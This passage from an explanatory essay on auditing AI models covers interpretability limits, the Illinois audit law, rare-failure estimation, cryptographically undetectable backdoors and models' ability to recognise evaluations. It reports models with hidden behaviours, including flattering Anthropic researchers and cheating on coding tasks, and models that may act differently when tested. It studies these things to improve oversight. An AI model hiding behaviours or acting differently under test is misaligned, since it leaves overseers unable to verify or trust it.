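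None of the internal tools helped the investigator find another behaviour, in which some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The generic prompts may not have activated anything connected with this behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a tool that makes the model write messages as if it were the user, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

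The investigator could follow up a hint about regulation by asking the model about regulation, so the finding did not depend on assuming that a match on P extends to Q. An auditor who finds nothing does have to make an assumption of this kind, that any problem would have left a sign on the inputs examined.

How much reassurance an unsuccessful search gives also depends on which models researchers tested the tools on. In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Suppose an auditor initially gives a model a 50 per cent chance of having a hidden behaviour, can check every guess, and confirms none. That probability then falls to 33 per cent if the model resembles the easiest kind, but only to 44 per cent if it resembles the hardest.

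These rates reflect the investigator's skill as well as the quality of the tools. For one model that cheats on programming tasks, the feature dictionary showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly for one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops in ordinary training. Real problems could therefore be harder to find.

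### Can interpretability give assurance beyond testing?

Amodei argues that interpretability could provide something like an MRI scan for AI, which would be highly likely to find tendencies to deceive, weaknesses in safeguards and many other problems. He thinks behaviour alone can't reliably reveal deception, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. He would "bet strongly" that such a scan will exist within five to ten years, and writes that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

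Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) in a personal capacity. He agrees that behaviour can mislead but objects that internal evidence has equally deep problems. He points out that current tools make errors and that it is difficult to prove a negative. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to be sure. He also doubts in general that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system "in a range of unpredictable situations". He concludes that, without a breakthrough, neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people.

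Nanda first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He later added a correction, because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. They still disagree, partly about what counts as success and partly about how research will progress, which current experiments can't settle. A scan that detects most problems would be very valuable, but passing it could not establish that a model has none of the problems the scan misses.

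Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one of several imperfect methods, since it may catch problems that the others miss. How much a second method adds depends on the inputs. Suppose two checks each miss 30 per cent of problems. If their misses are independent, 9 per cent of problems go undetected. But suppose each check still misses 30 per cent, and 20 per cent of all problems appear only on kinds of input that neither check includes. Both checks miss all of those, so about 21 per cent of problems go undetected even if the other misses are independent. An auditor who reads activations on the same prompts as the behavioural tests may therefore gain less than the separate success rates suggest.

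In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. The missing premise would then be unnecessary, because the description would be run in place of the model and would no longer have to match it. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they covered. A third doubted that internal evidence alone would persuade others that a model is deceptive, which is another reason to follow up internal findings with behavioural tests.

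Nanda's team has since stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. He explained the change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

In the talk, he argues for research that can be tested on today's models with tasks tied to concrete safety goals. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. Probes suit measurable tasks, but their scores can fall sharply on new inputs, as Kumar found when he changed only the style of the replies. Researchers who take a pragmatic approach therefore still have to state where each method has been shown to work.

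### What the law requires auditors to report

Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require interpretability tests, because it was unclear what a law should make companies do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

Illinois goes further and requires independent audits, though not interpretability tests. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), in July 2026 the Illinois statute was the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits, while legislators elsewhere were considering them. The bill, SB 315, passed both houses on 29 May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate's vote.

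The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls.

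The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the rules, "the methodology of the audit" and the nature of the information reviewed. The Act does not expressly require the report to state which inputs or conditions anyone tested, what tolerance they applied or which conditions remain untested, though an auditor might include some of this under methodology. But the audit concerns the developer's compliance, so a developer could pass by carrying out the tests in its own framework, even if those tests covered few of the situations people use the model in.

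Other parts of the Act would help a reader identify some of the gaps. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which together roughly outline Q. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A reader could see a gap if the summaries mentioned only English tests for a model that supports twenty languages, but the Act doesn't require the summaries to state the language of the tests.

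The Act also covers only some of the events that should prompt a new test. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. It does not have to publish one when different people start using an unmodified model, although this can undermine an earlier finding just as much. In the medical example, opening the model to patients would change the inputs but not the weights.

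Readers outside the company may not see everything the auditor records. The developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. If those come to include the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors in Illinois could have to state these conditions even if the law doesn't change.

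## What if the inputs are chosen to cause failure, or the model recognises the test?

A disagreement rate on P is an average over random inputs, so ordinary users can use it to estimate roughly how much disagreement to expect. It is much less informative when people can choose their inputs.

Suppose ten million people each send a model 20 messages a day, and a description of the model disagrees with it on one message in a million. Then about 200 of the 200 million daily messages cause a disagreement, and a typical user sends one about every 137 years. Now suppose someone finds such a message and 1,000 users start sending only that message. The rate across the service rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the tested rate, and for those users it is 100 per cent. The ratio bound from an earlier section can't limit this increase, because nobody knows in advance how popular a message will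 become.

An auditor is unlikely to find the message first. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 0.3 per cent chance of including any disagreement, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day, so rare failures will occur in use even if nobody looks for them.

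### Searching for disagreement

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as an average over a dataset. A stricter test replaces the average with a maximum:

max ‖f_model(x) − f_description(x)‖, over all inputs x in a set S.

An auditor can look for this maximum by adjusting an input step by step, as Golan and colleagues did to find images that two classifiers label differently. A single input with a difference above the tolerance disproves the claim that the model and its description agree throughout S.

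The result depends on which activation vectors S contains. On P, the readings of the two-neuron encodings A and B typically differ by about 0.1. If S contains every activation vector of length 1, the largest difference is 1.41, at (0.71, −0.71). If S contains only vectors whose two activations are within 0.3 of each other, which is true of 99.7 per cent of vectors on P, the largest difference is 0.3.

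A wide enough search will usually find an input on which an explanation fails, because explanations are approximations, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) notes. The auditor then has to judge whether anyone could plausibly send that input. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice.

If the search finds no difference above the tolerance, the auditor knows only that this search found none with this S and this amount of computation. The search may have stopped at a local peak, or S may have excluded the relevant inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme example, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code of fixed length). Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, so if a description were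 wrong only for inputs that produce that code, no practical search would reveal the error.

An auditor can make a failed search more informative by planting known disagreements in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. The count measures the search's success only on disagreements like the planted ones. An upper limit on the difference requires a proof that covers all of S, and such proofs so far exist only for small networks and narrow regions.

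In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient querying can distinguish some backdoored models from unaltered ones. The result limits what auditors can detect when they can only send inputs and read outputs, and have reason to distrust whoever trained the model. It does not concern accidental faults. It also limits auditors less if they can examine the weights, because the proof that backdoors remain undetectable even with full access covers only two simple types of model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifying the training process as one response.

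### Estimating the probability of outputs nobody has seen

An auditor can try to estimate how likely a failure is instead of searching for one. Wu and Hilton tested ways to do this on small transformers with one, two or four layers, estimating how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the token.

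One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output, then weights each input to correct for this. Suppose the output has a one in a million probability, and the new distribution makes every input that causes it 500,000 times as likely. Half the samples then produce the output, but each of those counts as only 1/500,000, so the average over all samples is still one in a million.

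Importance sampling works only if the new distribution covers the inputs that matter. If it gives some of them too little probability, the estimate may vary wildly or collapse, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains. Importance sampling would fail on the hash model for the same reason as the search, although the probability of a given code is easy to calculate if we treat the codes as random.

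Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an input that produces the token. Their main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. Suppose the token requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each occurring in one of every 1,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 66 of each, but probably no input with both. Recombination gives about 66 × 66 suitable pairs out of 65,536², or about one in a million.

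That answer is right if the two parts are independent. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and if their unusual values tend to occur together, the true probability is higher.

Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

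Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the activations pass a first threshold and a tenth of those pass a second, six such steps reach an event with a one-in-a-million probability. After each step, the method copies and varies the activations that passed. On the same models and inputs, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination tended to overestimate. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It scored better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, except on the two-layer model, where the two nearly tied. It scored worse when underestimates counted much more, so an auditor worried about catastrophic failures might prefer recombination.

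In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a network's weights to calculate approximately how the mean, covariance and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,700 random samples would take, they estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. However, the networks had random, untrained weights, and the inputs were Gaussian. They describe trained networks as a key challenge.

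All these estimates depend on the assumed inputs. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, in which each token is independent of the others, unlike in real messages. An auditor could treat disagreement between the model and its description as the rare output, but the estimated probability would apply only to the chosen distribution. Parulekar and Liu caution that their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because some of the activations they count may not correspond to any text.

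Jones and colleagues work with more realistic queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows a given harmful behaviour. They then use the ten highest values to predict the highest p in a larger set of queries, assuming that −log(−log p) for the highest p rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, if the highest p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000, the predicted highest p is about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and one in 60 among 100,000.

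In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They started from 100 to 1,000 queries and extended to at most 90,000. The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption.

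*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the model's answers instead of its inputs. The method samples answers from a less safe version of the model and reweights them to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query on a list. The auditor still has to choose the queries.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. It could then follow one rule on inputs that look like tests and another on the rest. A description of the first rule could match the model on every test but be wrong about its behaviour in deployment.

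Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each developer's closed models, the newest scored highest.

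These scores imply a minimum value for the total variation distance discussed in an earlier section. If the distance between two sources is t, no classifier can separate them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.89 requires a distance of at least 0.53. If test and deployment inputs are this far apart, the total variation bound allows a disagreement rate of 53 per cent in deployment, even if the rate in testing is zero.

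The scores depend on which deployment transcripts the researchers use. In a separate comparison, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variance in the ratings, although it should have explained none. Li and colleagues partly correct for this in their main results.

Researchers also measure how often a model says that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (its safety report on the model) reports that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

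A model's answers may not reflect what its activations contain. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open models, using 16 pairs of prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated real conversations from a set of honesty tests with an AUROC above 0.7, although probes at some other layers scored below chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the honesty tests showed no sign that it recognised a test. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's statements was below 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction.

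The probes may also be detecting topic and style rather than tests, since the honesty questions and the real conversations differ in both. Some deception probes apparently relied on such features. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores makes the probes look somewhat better than they are.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognise tests when asked, and explicitly leaves aside whether models use that ability.

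To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an experiment can use two versions of each task that differ only in the cues that suggest a test. This is better than comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the scenarios that prompt the remark may also be the ones where the right action is most obvious. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 10 of 500 runs with the cues and in 30 of 500 without them. The gap of 4 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

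Researchers can also leave the input alone and change the activations. Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "evaluation" side of the probe's direction. This made the models mention tests more often, but it doesn't show that they act more safely. Li and colleagues cite several other studies, including Anthropic's, in which strengthening or removing such directions did change safety-relevant behaviour. To attribute that change to recognition of the test, researchers also need to compare it with the effect of equally large changes in unrelated directions, since unnatural activations can alter behaviour by themselves.

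### Real inputs and internal evidence

One remedy is to draw the test inputs from real use, which should give the model fewer cues that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release. But past queries may not represent future ones, because people find new uses for a model and adversaries change their approach.

Another problem with replaying old conversations is that a different model wrote half of each one. Researchers have tried replacing the final reply with one from the model under test. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, but the original model's identity still explained 8.4 to 11.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, but these may be scarce before a release.

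A model's internals could reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. An auditor could suppress the direction associated with this recognition and repeat the safety tests. However, that direction comes from particular examples of tests and real use, such as Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs. If the model recognises a new kind of test by other signs, suppressing the direction may have no effect, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that recognition doesn't matter.

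Wu and Hilton propose a different use of rare-output estimation, in which the auditor constructs a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimates how often the model does something catastrophic on it. Suppose one input in a million from this distribution looks like real use to the model, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those. The estimator has to detect a probability of one in 100 million. Wu and Hilton's experiments included probabilities that small, but only for single tokens from small models. If the distribution omits some kind of message, even a correct estimate of zero doesn't show how the model would respond to such messages.
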